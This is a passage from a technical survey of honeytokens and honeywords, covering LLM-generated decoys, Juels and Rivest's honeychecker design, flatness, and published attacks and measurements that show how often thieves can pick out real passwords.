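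Legitimate users still need to know which version is real. FORGE and WE-FORGE put a cryptographic code in every version, and users identify the genuine one with their private key, so only the key has to stay secret. An intruder who is still inside the network could watch which version a user opens.

### Honeytokens from language models

WE-FORGE needed a collection of patents and about 40 hours of training before it could alter a document. General-purpose language models do not need that preparation. In *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!*, Reti, Becker and colleagues (2024) used them to produce seven kinds of decoy: false passwords, invoices, configuration files, logs, databases, lists of network services, and robots.txt files, which list the parts of a website that search engines should leave alone. They assembled 210 prompts from 16 building blocks and compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and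 Gemini. The best prompt for one model was not always the best for another.

The researchers measured quality for only two of the seven kinds. For robots.txt files, they compared the models' output with real files from 846 popular websites and asked experts to rate it. For false passwords, they used an existing attack program that tries to pick out the real password. It succeeded 15.15% of the time against the models' output, compared with 29.29% for the methods Juels and Rivest proposed in 2013. Much stronger models have since replaced all four models tested, so these figures show what was possible in 2024.

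By 2025 researchers were using language models to fill copies of entire web applications with synthetic records, so that intruders could explore a convincing system without reaching anyone's real data. However, a general model lacks an insider's knowledge of a company's customers and current projects. To address this, Reti and colleagues let the user add data from a real network to the prompt, which makes the decoy more realistic but also gives the thief some true information.

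## How honeywords work

A planted login catches only thieves who find and use it. Honeywords extend the trap to every account on a system, so anyone who logs in with a password from a stolen file risks setting off an alarm.

Without such a trap, the theft of a password file is easy to miss because the thief cracks the hashes on their own computer and then logs in with the correct password, as the user would. When Juels and Rivest proposed honeywords in 2013, a single graphics processor could test nearly three billion guesses a second against some hash functions. One billion guesses were enough to find about 40% of the passwords people chose when the only rule was a minimum of eight characters. A slower hash function delays the cracking, but it also slows down legitimate logins and doesn't reveal the theft.

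Some administrators already added entirely fake accounts to their systems. Nobody uses such an account, so a login with its password shows that someone has cracked the password file. However, a thief may be able to tell the fake usernames from the real ones and avoid them. A thief who wants a particular person's account has no reason to try a fake one.

### Kamouflage, a precursor

*Kamouflage* (Bojinov, Bursztein and colleagues, 2010) aims to protect the password vault on a stolen laptop or phone, where a thief can guess the master password offline. It hides the real set of passwords among thousands of false sets, each encrypted under its own false master password. With 10,000 sets, a thief who had cracked them all would still need about 5,000 login attempts on live websites, on average, to find the real one.

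The false sets had to reflect people's habits. Of 87 students and researchers the group surveyed, 81% reused passwords across websites, and many chose related ones, so a set of unrelated passwords would have looked odd. Kamouflage split each real password into words, numbers and symbols, then replaced each part with another of the same type and length. It might turn jones34monkey and jones34chuck into tiger52carpet and tiger52maple. The group also suggested giving each website a few of the false passwords, so that the site could block the account if anyone tried one. They called these honeywords, which Juels and Rivest believe was the first use of the term.

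In *Cracking-Resistant Password Vaults using Natural Language Encoders*, Chatterjee, Bonneau and colleagues (2015) described a serious flaw in Kamouflage, which built its false master passwords on the pattern of the real one. If the real one was password@123, every false one also had eight letters, a symbol and three digits. A thief who cracked any of the sets learned this pattern and could skip all guesses that did not fit it. With 1,000 sets, the attack took about 40% less computation on average than an attack on ordinary encryption, plus a handful of online logins, so the decoys made users less safe. Chatterjee and colleagues designed a replacement, NoCrack, which stores no decoys and instead generates a false vault whenever someone enters a wrong master password, as in honey encryption.

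### From setup to login

Suppose that a user called Alice chooses the password BG+7y45. The system generates honeywords to go with it and puts the whole list in random order. Juels and Rivest call every entry in the list a sweetword, whether it is real or false, and recommend *k* = 20 sweetwords per user. Their paper illustrates the idea with a shorter list:

1. BG+7q03
2. BG+7m55
3. BG+7y45
4. BG+7o92

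The system stores the hashes of these four sweetwords, in order, beside Alice's username and keeps no readable copy of the list. It then sends the message "Set: Alice, 3" to the honeychecker, a separate server, which records the number 3. The honeychecker never receives the password, the honeywords or their hashes. Alice does not need to know about any of this.

Each hash depends on Alice's salt and on the sweetword's position in the list. If the position were left out, a thief could hash a guess once and compare the result with all of Alice's entries.

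When someone tries to log in as Alice, the system hashes what they typed and looks for a match in her list. Alice's password matches the third entry, so the system sends "Check: Alice, 3", which the honeychecker confirms is correct. A mistyped password usually matches nothing, and the system refuses the login as usual. If a thief has cracked the file and types BG+7m55, the system finds a match at the second entry and sends "Check: Alice, 2". The honeychecker has 3 on record for Alice, so it raises an alarm. The main system doesn't store which entry is the real password, so a thief who copies everything on it cannot tell the password from the honeywords.

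If Alice changes her password, the system generates a new list and sends the honeychecker a new "Set" message.

Each site decides how to respond to an alarm. It can refuse the login, let the thief in and trace the connection, or divert the thief to a honeypot. It can lock Alice's account until she chooses a new password, perhaps in person, or make every user choose one. The honeychecker can also alert an administrator without replying to the main system, so the thief notices nothing. Sites can vary both the response and the number of sweetwords by user, so an administrator's account might have 200 sweetwords.

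Juels and Rivest limited the honeychecker to two commands because a simple machine is easier to secure. They advise running it on a different operating system from the login server and under different management, so that one mistake does not expose both machines. The machines must also authenticate their messages, or an attacker could send a false "Set" command or trigger alarms at will.

If the honeychecker breaks down, the main system can temporarily accept any sweetword as a valid password and save the "Check" messages for later. This lets users keep logging in, but it gives attackers a reason to cut the connection between the two systems. During the outage, a thief can log in with a honeyword, and the site finds out only when the honeychecker is working again and processes the saved messages. The site could instead refuse all logins until then.

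Kevin Bowers and Rivest later showed how to add honeywords to Django, a common toolkit for building websites. Django's password field could hold at most two hashes, so they put the lists of hashes in a separate table and wrote a new routine for checking passwords. These changes are small, but *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) reports that no major authentication platform has adopted honeywords, and argues that they need more research on flatness, integration and reliability before they are practical.

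### The guessing game

Juels and Rivest define flatness through a game. A user chooses a password, the system generates the list, and the attacker sees all *k* sweetwords in readable form. The attacker then either names the position of the real password or passes. Naming the right position wins the game, and naming a honeyword sets off the alarm. Let *z* be the attacker's probability of winning, given that they do not pass. A method of generating honeywords is ε-flat if

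ε = the largest *z* that any attacker can achieve

An attacker who guesses at random picks the real password with probability 1/*k*, so ε cannot be lower than that. A method whose ε equals 1/*k* is perfectly flat. With such a method and 20 sweetwords, even the best attacker sets off the alarm 95% of the time.

Because *z* covers only the lists on which the attacker guesses, ε can be much higher than the average success rate over all users. An attacker can pass on most accounts and guess only where one entry stands out. A few distinctive passwords are therefore enough to make ε high, even if the method is almost flat for all other users.

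Honeywords can expose a large theft even when they are far from flat. An attacker who picks the real password half the time has only about a 0.1% chance of getting into ten accounts without setting off an alarm. If the attacker is right three times in four, the chance is still only about 6%. Flatness matters much more for protecting a single account, because an attacker who wants only that account needs just one correct guess.

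### The likelihood attack

The attacker's best strategy is the ratio rule that Juels gives for decoys in general, applied to passwords. Let *U*(*x*) be the chance that a user chooses *x* as a password, and *G*(*x*) the chance that the generator produces *x* as a honeyword. Suppose that the generator produces each honeyword independently and that a list has three entries, *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃. If the first is the real password, the probability of this list is proportional to

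*U*(*w*₁) · *G*(*w*₂) · *G*(*w*₃)

since a user chose the first entry and the generator produced the other two. Multiplying and dividing by *G*(*w*₁) gives

[*G*(*w*₁) · *G*(*w*₂) · *G*(*w*₃)] · *U*(*w*₁)/*G*(*w*₁)

The part in square brackets is the same whichever entry is real, so the attacker can ignore it and pick the entry with the largest ratio *U*/*G*. The probability that an entry is real is its ratio divided by the sum of all the ratios. The same reasoning works for a list of any length.

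In the following example the frequencies are invented. Blink182 is a case that Bowers and Rivest use, after the name of a rock band.

| Sweetword | *U*, per billion | *G*, per billion | *U*/*G* | Chance of being real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123asdf | 600 | 600 | 1 | 5% |
| Blink182 | 320 | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Froggy71 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 10% |
| Graph128 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5% |

Users choose 123asdf more often than any other password in the table, but the generator produces it just as often, so its popularity does not help the attacker. They choose Blink182 16 times as often as the generator produces it, because it contains the name of a band they know, which the generator does not take into account. An attacker who picks Blink182 is right 80% of the time, compared with 25% for a blind guess.

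### Ways to generate honeywords

Juels and Rivest describe several ways to generate honeywords, which differ mainly in how much they rely on the user's choice of password.

Tweaking changes a few characters of the user's password at random, replacing letters with letters and digits with digits. Alice's list came from tweaking her last three characters. The method is perfectly flat if users are equally likely to choose any of the variants, but this condition fails when the characters mean something. Tweaking the end of 57*flavors produces endings such as "flavrbn" and "flavctz", which make the real password obvious. It also fails for digits, because people who put a single digit in a password choose 1 about half the time. The system can compensate by choosing popular characters more often.

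A password model generates honeywords from a large collection of real passwords without using Alice's own. The simple model in the paper's appendix copies a password from the collection one character at a time. Before each new character, it has a 10% chance of switching to another password of the same length and a 40% chance of switching to one with the same preceding character. It produces strings such as kebrton1, forlinux and pizzhemix01. The method is flat if the model produces each password about as often as users choose it. It fails on a password like NewtonSaid:F=ma, which a physicist might choose but the model would hardly ever generate. It can also fail if Alice's password contains personal information, because a thief who finds her dog's name online can look for it in her list.

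The model sometimes adds what Juels and Rivest call a "tough nut", a string so long and random that a thief will never crack its hash. A thief who has cracked 18 of 20 entries then can't rule out that the real password is one of the other two.

With take-a-tail, the system chooses the end of the password. If Alice proposes RedEye2, the system tells her to add 413, and her password becomes RedEye2413. The honeywords also begin with RedEye2 but have other random endings. Since the real ending is random too, the method is perfectly flat whatever Alice proposes. She could undermine it by changing her password repeatedly until she got an ending she liked, but most systems prohibit such frequent changes. The three digits also make her password 1,000 times harder to guess, but she has to remember them, and Juels and Rivest left open how well users would accept this.

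Random pick starts with a complete list of possible passwords and chooses one at random as the real password. It is always perfectly flat, because the list is made before the choice and so contains no information about which entry was chosen. The user could supply the list, but this would be a burden, and she might later type one of the rejected entries by mistake. Juels and Rivest thought the method more suitable for program-generated passwords.

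The hybrid method, which Juels and Rivest recommend, uses a password model first and then tweaks the digits of every result. One of their examples has four versions each of abacad, snurfle and zinja, with different three-digit endings. The order matters because tweaking first would leave the real password as the only one with near-copies in the list. With ten groups of ten, an attacker has a 1% chance of picking the real password if the conditions for both methods hold. If only one holds, the attacker can narrow the list to ten candidates and has a 10% chance.

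| Method | Perfectly flat when | Can someone who knows the password easily cause a false alarm? | Does it protect a password reused at another site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweaking | Users are equally likely to choose any variant | Yes | No |
| Password model | The model matches users' choices | No | No |
| Take-a-tail | Always | Yes, but less easily with longer endings | Yes |
| Random pick | Always | No | Yes |
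| Hybrid | Both of the first two conditions hold | No | No |

Juels and Rivest did not rate random pick on the last two points. The answers here assume that each site uses a program to generate its own list.

The two methods that are always flat make users remember something they did not choose. The other three let users choose, so their flatness depends on how well the defender can predict those choices. Reti and colleagues' test of Juels and Rivest's methods suggests that predicting them is difficult.

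### False alarms

A user can enter a honeyword by mistyping her password, especially if the two differ by one digit. For passwords that end in three digits, Juels and Rivest suggest making all the endings in a list differ by multiples of a small prime number such as 13. Getting one digit wrong, or swapping two neighbouring digits, never changes a number by a multiple of 13, so neither mistake can produce a honeyword.

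Someone who knows the real password can also cause a false alarm on purpose, without stealing the file. This could be Alice herself or a phisher who tricked her into revealing her password. *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (2023) calls such a person a false-positive attacker and assumes they also know how the site generates honeywords. If the site makes honeywords by changing two digits of the password and stores 20 sweetwords, 19 of the 99 other variants are honeywords. One guess has a 19% chance of triggering the alarm, and five different guesses have about a 66% chance.

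With three-digit endings there are 999 other variants, and the chance of success per guess falls to about 2%. But the protection against typing mistakes cancels this gain. If all endings differ by multiples of 13, an attacker who knows the rule has only about 76 to choose from, and the chance per guess rises to 25%.

The danger from deliberate alarms depends on how the site responds. If a single alarm forces every user to choose a new password, any user can cause that disruption. If the site routinely ignores alarms, a real thief can disguise an attack as a prank. Fake accounts help because no user or phisher knows their passwords, so an attempt to use one suggests that the password file was stolen. With the hybrid method, the site can also ignore near-copies of the real password and respond only to honeywords from the other groups. Someone who knows only the real password is very unlikely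 to guess those honeywords, but a thief who picks at random from ten groups of ten still chooses one 90% of the time.

### One password at two sites

Suppose Alice uses the same password at a shop and a forum, and each site generates its own honeywords from a password model. A thief who steals and cracks both files can compare her two lists. The honeywords differ, so the only entry in both lists is almost certainly her password. Juels and Rivest call this an intersection attack. The thief would need only one file if neither site used honeywords.

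A thief with only the shop's file can try Alice's sweetwords at the forum, which treats the shop's honeywords as ordinary wrong passwords and raises no alarm. If the 20 entries are equally likely, the thief needs 10.5 attempts on average, and a limit of five attempts stops the attack 75% of the time. If the forum has no honeywords and its file is stolen, the thief learns Alice's password outright and can use it at the shop without setting off the alarm. Because people often reuse passwords, the shop's protection depends partly on how other sites store them.

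Take-a-tail avoids these problems by giving Alice a different random ending at each site. Two sites can also prevent the intersection attack by generating identical lists. If both replace the last digit of her password with each of the ten digits, they store the same ten sweetwords, so comparing the lists doesn't help an attacker identify her password.

A thief can make a similar comparison at a single site by obtaining its password file both before and after Alice changes her password. People often change only a character or two, so if the system generates entirely new honeywords from a model, her old and new passwords may be the only two entries that resemble each other.

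### What disclosure costs

The method for generating honeywords can be public. In the likelihood attack, the attacker already knows how often the generator produces each honeyword, but this knowledge does not help against a perfectly flat method.

The honeychecker's table of positions does have to stay secret, although it is no use for logging in without the password file.

Juels and Rivest intended that a site that lost both its password file and its honeychecker would be no worse off than with ordinary hashing, but tweaking can fall slightly short of that. Suppose Alice's password is Hungry3741 and the system, which favours popular endings, stores Hungry3123 as a honeyword. A thief who tries common endings first may crack the honeyword early and learn that her password starts with Hungry3. Finding the last three digits then takes at most 1,000 guesses. Ordinary hashing would not have given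 the thief this hint. Kamouflage's decoys also revealed something about the secret they came from, and the weakness was more serious there.

Honeywords offer much less protection against an intruder who remains on the main system, because the intruder can record passwords as users type them or alter the login program so that it stops contacting the honeychecker. Juels and Rivest assumed that the thief copies the password file without keeping control of the system, and left defence against such active attacks as an open problem.

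## How often attackers pick out the real password

Juels and Rivest supported their methods with arguments and examples but did not test them on real passwords. No major authentication platform uses honeywords, so researchers test them by simulating thefts. They take passwords leaked from ordinary sites, generate honeywords for each, and count how often an attack program picks the real password. With the recommended 20 sweetwords (the real password and 19 honeywords), a blind guess is right 5% of the time.

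### Leaked passwords and personal data

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *A Security Analysis of Honeywords*, ran the first large tests, on 104 million passwords from ten sites. In most tests, they split a site's passwords at random into two halves, gave one to the attacker as a stand-in for earlier leaks, and protected the other with honeywords. This favours the attacker, because a leak from another site would match the target less closely. Wang and colleagues reply that many sites have leaked passwords more than once.

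Their simplest attack picks the sweetword that appears most often in the leaked half. Averaged over the ten sites, it found the real password 29% to 33% of the time, depending on how the site generated its honeywords. The rate for individual sites ranged from 12% to 55%. The attack works because the generators rarely produce popular passwords. At Dodonew, a Chinese online shop, 1.44% of users had chosen 123456, but no method produced it as a honeyword for more than 0.006% of accounts, so if it was in a user's list, it was almost certainly the real password.

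The attack also works with less closely matched passwords. Using passwords from RockYou, an English-language site, it identified 20% of the Dodonew passwords protected by tweaking. An attacker with no leaked passwords did better, identifying 33% by counting how often each sweetword appeared in the stolen file. Counting works because a popular password appears in thousands of lists, while each honeyword made by random changes appears in few.

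A list of leaked passwords can rank only the sweetwords on it, which were about a quarter of those in the Dodonew test. Wang and colleagues therefore tried two statistical models that password crackers use, both of which can score passwords that are not on the list. A Markov model estimates the chance of each character from the few characters before it. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) splits a password into runs of letters, digits and symbols. For mice@123, it multiplies the frequency of the pattern (four letters, one symbol, three digits) by the frequencies of "mice", "@" and "123" among runs of the same kind. With the best attack for each method of generating honeywords, success rose to between 34% and 49%.

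The group then gave the attacker personal data such as the user's name, birthday and email address. The models learned how people in general build passwords from such details, and the attacker filled in each victim's details. With one guess, the attacker now picked out the real password 57% to 68% of the time.

The table shows results for four of Juels and Rivest's methods. The syntax model keeps the real password's pattern but replaces each run of letters or digits. The simple model copies characters from a collection of passwords.

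| Method | Leaked list, average of ten sites | Best attack without personal data, Dodonew | Best attack with personal data, Dodonew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweaking | 33% | 49% | 62% |
| Syntax model | 29% | 44% | 68% |
| Hybrid | 32% | 48% | 64% |
| Simple model | 32% | 34% | 57% |

The last two columns come from one group of about 160,000 Dodonew users, 51% of whom had put personal details in their passwords. That was the highest share among the nine groups that Wang and colleagues examined. The share was 13% among members of a hacker forum, so personal data would probably help an attacker less there. The syntax model did best against the leaked list and worst against personal data, presumably because it replaces a user's name with unrelated letters, so only the real password contains the name.

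### Accounts entered before the alarm

Flatness measures an attacker's success with one guess at one account. Wang and colleagues added two curves. The flatness curve shows the chance of finding the real password within the first *x* guesses at an account, which is *x*/*k* for a perfect method. This curve matters at sites that allow a few honeyword logins before locking an account. The success-number curve shows how many accounts across the whole site the attacker has entered by the *x*-th honeyword login.

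A simple calculation connects the two. Suppose that each guess succeeds with probability *e*, that the attacker tries each account once, and that the first honeyword raises the alarm. The attacker enters at least one account with probability *e*, at least two with probability *e*², and so on. The average number of accounts entered before the alarm is therefore

*e* + *e*² + *e*³ + … = *e*/(1 − *e*)

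With a perfect method and 20 sweetwords per account, an attacker gets into an average of 0.05 accounts before trying a honeyword. The average rises to 0.43 if *e*, the chance of picking the real password, is 0.30, and to 2.1 if *e* is 0.68. On these figures, even an attacker with personal data gets into only about two accounts, which would make honeywords a good alarm despite their poor flatness.

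However, the calculation assumes that the attacker tries accounts in random order. Suppose a site has 10,000 accounts, and the real password is obvious in a quarter of them and impossible to tell from the honeywords in the rest. One guess per account then succeeds about 29% of the time. An attacker who chooses accounts at random gets into 0.4 accounts on average before setting off the alarm, but one who starts with the obvious ones gets into 2,500.

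To find the easy accounts, Wang and colleagues' program divides each sweetword's frequency by the total for its list. In one of their examples, the most common sweetword in a list has a frequency of 3% and the other nineteen have 2.9% each. In a second list, the most common has 2.8% and the others have 0.1% each. The top sweetword in the first list is slightly more common, but it makes up only 5% of its list's total, compared with 60% in the second, so the attacker should try the second account first.

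At Dodonew, where the flatness of tweaking was 0.38, an attacker working in random order would have entered about 6,000 accounts by the 10,000th honeyword login. Wang and colleagues' attack entered about 820,000 by then, or 10% of the accounts in the test. Against a perfect method of generating honeywords, it would have entered 526. Juels and Rivest offered the reassurance that an attacker who is right half the time will almost never enter ten accounts unnoticed. These results show that this holds only if the attacker cannot tell in which accounts the real password is easy to pick out.

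### Better generators

A site can use the crackers' models to produce honeywords that resemble real passwords more closely. Wang and colleagues also tested this, with an attack that divides a sweetword's frequency among leaked passwords by its probability under the site's model. Honeywords from a PCFG had a flatness of 0.18 and those from a Markov model 0.26, both better than the older methods on the same data. If the attack had taken accounts in random order, it would have entered fewer than one on average before its first mistake. But some accounts remained very easy to guess, and by starting with those it entered 58,122 accounts before its first mistake against the PCFG and 150,459 against the Markov model.

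A list of leaked passwords reproduces popular passwords accurately but not rare ones, while a PCFG does the reverse. When Wang and colleagues drew honeywords equally from a list, a PCFG and a Markov model, flatness improved to 0.11. The attacker got into 1,113 accounts by the 10,000th honeyword login, about twice as many as with a perfect method.

In a 2022 follow-up, Wang and other colleagues considered attackers who might also know users' personal data, their registration order, both, or neither. Registration order can help an attacker if the site trains its generator on existing users' passwords, because it shows what the generator had learned when it made each list. For each of these four types of attacker, the group built generators that used the same information. The generators did well against the attackers they were designed for but required the site to bring personal data into its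 password system.

The honeywords could also set off false alarms. Wang and Reiter (*Bernoulli Honeywords*, 2022) point out that someone who had stolen nothing could guess one of the best generator's honeywords within 100 tries more than 6% of the time, even after the site had banned 100,000 common passwords. The designers suggested waiting for three honeywords before raising the alarm, but that also gives a real thief more chances.

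### The strongest possible attack

Flatness is the success rate of the best possible attacker, so testing any one attack gives only a lower bound on it. Against the same tweaked honeywords at Dodonew, an attack using the leaked list picked out the real password 38% of the time, one using the Markov model 41% and one using the PCFG 47%. Testing only the first attack would have overstated the honeywords' security. The 0.11 for mixed models is also a lower bound, as is the 15% that Reti and colleagues measured by running one existing attack program against honeywords from language models.

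*Bayesian Advantage of Re-Identification Attack in the Shuffle Model* (2025) explains why earlier researchers settled for studying particular attacks they had chosen. The best attack depends on how often people choose each possible password, which nobody knows exactly. Su, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *An Information-theoretic Security Analysis of Honeyword*, avoided the problem by assuming an attacker who knows these frequencies. This attacker can carry out the likelihood attack perfectly, using the exact ratio *U*/*G* of how often users choose each sweetword to how often the generator produces it.

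Let *H*(*x*) be the chance that a honeyword's ratio is at most *x*. If the real password has a ratio of *r*, the attacker succeeds when all *k* − 1 honeywords have lower ratios, which happens with probability *H*(*r*) to the power *k* − 1. Flatness is the average of this over all the passwords users choose. To calculate the average, Su and colleagues use the fact that passwords with a ratio of *x* are, by definition, *x* times as common among users' choices as among honeywords. If the generator can produce every password that users choose, the result is

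ε = (1/*k*) · [*M* − ∫ *H*(*x*)ᵏ d*x*]

where *M* is the highest ratio of any password and the integral runs from 0 to *M*. For real passwords, which are separate items, a sum replaces the integral.

If the ratios of the honeywords are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, a mild mismatch, the formula gives a flatness of 7.3% with 20 sweetwords, not much worse than the 5% from random guessing. Real passwords are far more uneven. In a common approximation, the frequency of the *r*-th most popular password is proportional to 1/*r*^0.7. If the site draws its honeywords uniformly from all possible passwords, the strongest attacker picks the real password about 37% of the time with 20 sweetwords, and still about 20% of the time with 175.

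Some generators cannot produce certain passwords that users choose. An attacker who knows the generator recognises such a password however many honeywords surround it. As *k* grows, flatness therefore behaves roughly like *a*/*k* + *b*, where *b* is the share of users with passwords the generator cannot produce. Adding honeywords reduces only the first term. When Wang and colleagues split Dodonew's passwords into two halves, 4.54 million distinct passwords in the test half did not occur in the other half. For a generator that copied passwords from that other half, *b* would be at least 56%, or 4.54 million of the 8.13 million test accounts.

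Su and colleagues also related flatness to total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is half the sum of the differences between *U* and *G* over all passwords, ignoring their signs. They proved that

distance/*k* ≤ ε − 1/*k* ≤ distance

so a site with 20 sweetwords and a distance of 0.1 can be sure that no attacker who knows only *U* and *G* is right more than 15% of the time. Getting that close takes a lot of data. For a distribution based on 130,000 passwords, the models needed between one and two million samples, and for one based on five million they needed between 5 and 50 million, depending on the model. Even these figures are optimistic, since the experiments assumed that the true distribution had the same form as the model learning it. People's actual choices need not fit any of the models.

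A real attacker does not know *U* exactly and will do worse than Su and colleagues' attacker. But the limit calculated from *U* does not apply to an attacker who knows something about a particular user, because *U* describes users as a group and that knowledge makes some passwords much more likely than they are for the population.

### Passwords from other sites

In *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy*, Zonghao Huang, Lujo Bauer and Michael Reiter assumed that the attacker knows the user's passwords at other sites. Such passwords are easy to obtain. A 2020 report counted more than 15 billion stolen logins circulating on criminal markets.

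The group started from 1.4 billion leaked pairs of email addresses and passwords and sorted them by user. This left 196 million people with an average of 2.9 passwords each, and 48.5% of them had used a password more than once. For each simulated theft, the researchers protected one of a user's passwords with honeywords and gave the attacker the rest. The attacker used a neural network trained to recognise passwords that the same person might choose, and picked the sweetword most similar to any of the user's other passwords.

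Defending against this attacker makes false alarms easier to cause. Suppose Alice uses maple77 at a forum and maple78 at a shop. If the shop's honeywords are unrelated to her password, a thief who knows the forum password will spot maple78 at once. If the shop stores similar honeywords, such as maple71 and maple79, anyone who knows her password can guess some of them and cause a false alarm.

Huang and colleagues tested 22 honeyword generators for missed breaches and false alarms. Each account had 19 honeywords, and entering any of them set off an alarm. A breach was missed if the thief picked the real password. To measure false alarms, they gave someone who knew the real password and the generator 1,000 guesses at the honeywords. An ideal generator would miss 5% of breaches and cause almost no false alarms. The lowest miss rate was 54%, for a neural network that makes small edits to the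 real password, but that network's false-alarm rate was 89%. Honeywords from the language model GPT-3 missed 58% of breaches. Every generator had a false-alarm rate above 27%.

Raising the alarm only after several honeywords have been entered reduces false alarms, but every generator whose false-alarm rate fell close to zero this way missed more than 81% of breaches. With 99 honeywords stored per account, the lowest miss rate fell only to 47%, and every generator had a false-alarm rate of at least 34%.

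In about 43% of accounts, one of the sweetwords exactly matched a password the attacker already had, usually because the user had reused it. When the attacker tried only these accounts, almost every breach went undetected with most generators, and 93% went undetected even with the best one. An attacker could therefore take over about two in five accounts at most sites with little risk of detection.

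The results apply only to people with at least two leaked passwords, because the researchers removed everyone else from the data. A site whose users are less exposed would do better. But a better attack than the one the researchers chose could raise the miss rates. They also allowed only 1,000 guesses for causing a false alarm, while some experts advise sites to plan for a million guesses at a single account.

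### Passwords made by a program

A password manager that generates a different random password for each site prevents the reuse that helped the attacker. Its passwords are also too long to crack from a strong hash, so honeywords matter for these passwords mainly when a site uses a weak hash, or when it encrypts passwords instead of hashing them and the attacker gets the key.

Ordinary honeywords are nearly useless when a password manager generated the real password, because they look like human choices and the real password is obviously the random string. Huang and colleagues tried generating the honeywords with password managers too, using 38 combinations of settings from LastPass and 1Password. The settings determine, for example, whether a password contains symbols or avoids characters that look alike. A thief who knows some of the user's other passwords can work out the usual settings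 and discard the sweetwords that do not fit. A site that used one fixed combination for everybody, or picked one at random, missed more than 94% of breaches.

The site did far better when it inferred the settings from the user's password and generated honeywords to match, with a miss rate close to the ideal 5% and almost no false alarms. But a thief who has many of the user's passwords may be able to identify the settings more accurately than the site, which sees only one. When the researchers gave the thief 99 of a user's other passwords, the miss rate rose for some settings for this reason. The test also assumed that users never change their settings. To check this, the researchers compared the password rules of popular websites and estimated that a user could visit more than six sites, on average, before one forced a change.

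### Bernoulli honeywords

Wang and Reiter doubted that a site could keep up with attackers who know more about its users than it does. They put controlling false alarms first and accepted that a thief might enter some accounts unnoticed. Administrators will ignore unreliable alarms, and they may not act even on good evidence. Wang and Reiter cite a study in which DeBlasio and colleagues told 18 sites that someone had apparently stolen their passwords. Only a third replied, one said it would make users change their passwords, and none told its users.

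In their scheme, every possible password except the real one has the same small chance *p* of being a honeyword for a given account. The choices are independent, like tosses of a heavily weighted coin, which statisticians call Bernoulli trials. Someone who makes *l* different wrong guesses at one account hits at least one honeyword with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ˡ

Knowing the user's birthday, other passwords or even the real password does not change this probability. Wang and Reiter chose *p* so that a four-month campaign of ten million guesses, spread over either ten accounts or a thousand, would have at most a 10% chance of causing a false alarm. This makes *p* about one in 95 million. If such campaigns ran back to back, the site would expect less than one false alarm in three years.

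No site could list that many honeywords, so the scheme stores them in a Bloom filter, a row of positions that are each on or off. The main experiments used 128 positions per account. Twenty hash functions each convert a password into one position, and a password matches the filter if all its positions are on. The site switches on the real password's positions and enough random others for the desired share of all passwords to match, which takes about 51 positions in total. The honeychecker stores only the positions of the real password. At login, the site rejects a password that does not match the filter, without raising an alarm. It sends one that matches to the honeychecker, which accepts it if its positions are those of the real password and otherwise raises the alarm.

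A thief who steals the filter tries passwords from most to least likely until one matches, then logs in with it. If the real password is among the thief's first million guesses, there is about a 1% chance that a honeyword comes before it. If it is the ten-billionth guess, about 100 honeywords come first. The scheme therefore protects users with strong passwords well but offers almost no protection if the password is weak.

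Wang and Reiter's simulations reflect this difference. Their weakest passwords came from a Chinese train-ticketing site, and they assumed that the thief also had the users' personal data. Starting with the easiest accounts, the thief could enter about 20% of them before the chance of detection reached one half. Detection became almost certain at 26%. The 20% figure fell to 13.6% if the site rejected passwords that were easy to guess from a user's name, and to 6.4% if it also considered birth dates. With stronger passwords from Carnegie Mellon University and the Neopets website, detection was nearly certain after a single account.

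These figures depend on straight lines fitted to published guessing curves. For the ticketing site, the curve covered only the first 1,000 guesses, and the line extends far beyond them. Wang and Reiter call their estimate of the effect of rejecting passwords very rough. At Carnegie Mellon, the fitted line implies that nobody's password is among the first seven million or so guesses, so the simulation leaves out the weak passwords a thief would try first. Reducing false alarms also lets a thief enter more accounts undetected. When Wang and Reiter lowered the limit on false alarms per campaign from 10% to 0.001%, a thief could enter more than 65% of the ticketing accounts before the chance of detection reached 50%.

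Huang and colleagues consider this change of aim sensible as long as no generator keeps both kinds of error low. A thief who targets one account with a weak password will probably get in unnoticed, but one who tries to take over many accounts will probably trigger an alarm that the site can trust.

Wang and Reiter also adapted their scheme to Amnesia, an earlier design that needs no honeychecker and keeps nothing secret from the thief. Amnesia marks the password used in the latest successful login and marks the other sweetwords at random. The user always enters the same password, so it stays marked. If a thief logs in with a honeyword, the real password may lose its mark, in which case the user's next login raises the alarm. But a thief who copies the database after each of the user's logins can discard every sweetword that loses its mark, until few candidates remain.

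## What repeated observation reveals

A thief learns only a little from each copy of Amnesia's database, but can learn more by copying it repeatedly. Many decoys have a similar weakness, and simple statistics show how many observations an attacker needs to exploit it.

### Counting looks

The starting point is total variation distance, which Su and colleagues applied to honeywords. If *P*(*x*) is the chance of observing *x* on a real system and *Q*(*x*) the chance of observing it on a decoy, the distance is

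½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

where the sum covers every possible observation. It is 0 if decoys and real systems look exactly alike, and 1 if no observation can come from both. An attacker who gets one look at a system that is equally likely to be real or false, and makes the best use of it, judges correctly with probability ½ + distance/2.

Suppose 50% of real systems and 60% of decoys run an outdated web server. The shares with and without this trait each differ by 0.1, so the distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. With one look, the attacker can judge correctly 55% of the time.

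Now suppose the attacker finds a large group of machines that are either all real or all decoys. After *n* looks, the attacker expects to find the trait on 0.5*n* machines if they are real and 0.6*n* if they are decoys. The gap between these counts grows in proportion to *n*, while the random variation in each count grows only with √*n*. The standard deviations are 0.50√*n* and 0.49√*n*. To keep both kinds of error at 5%, the attacker needs a cut-off that lies 1.645 standard deviations from each expected count, so

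0.1*n* = 1.645 × (0.50 + 0.49) × √*n*

which gives an *n* of about 265. The attacker concludes that the machines are decoys if at least 146 of them have the trait. After only ten looks, the attacker would judge correctly about 63% of the time.

| Real systems with the trait | Decoys with the trait | Total variation distance | Looks needed for 5% error each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 0.01 | about 27,000 |
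| 50% | 55% | 0.05 | about 1,080 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.10 | about 265 |
| None | 10% | 0.10 | 29 |
| None | All | 1 | 1 |

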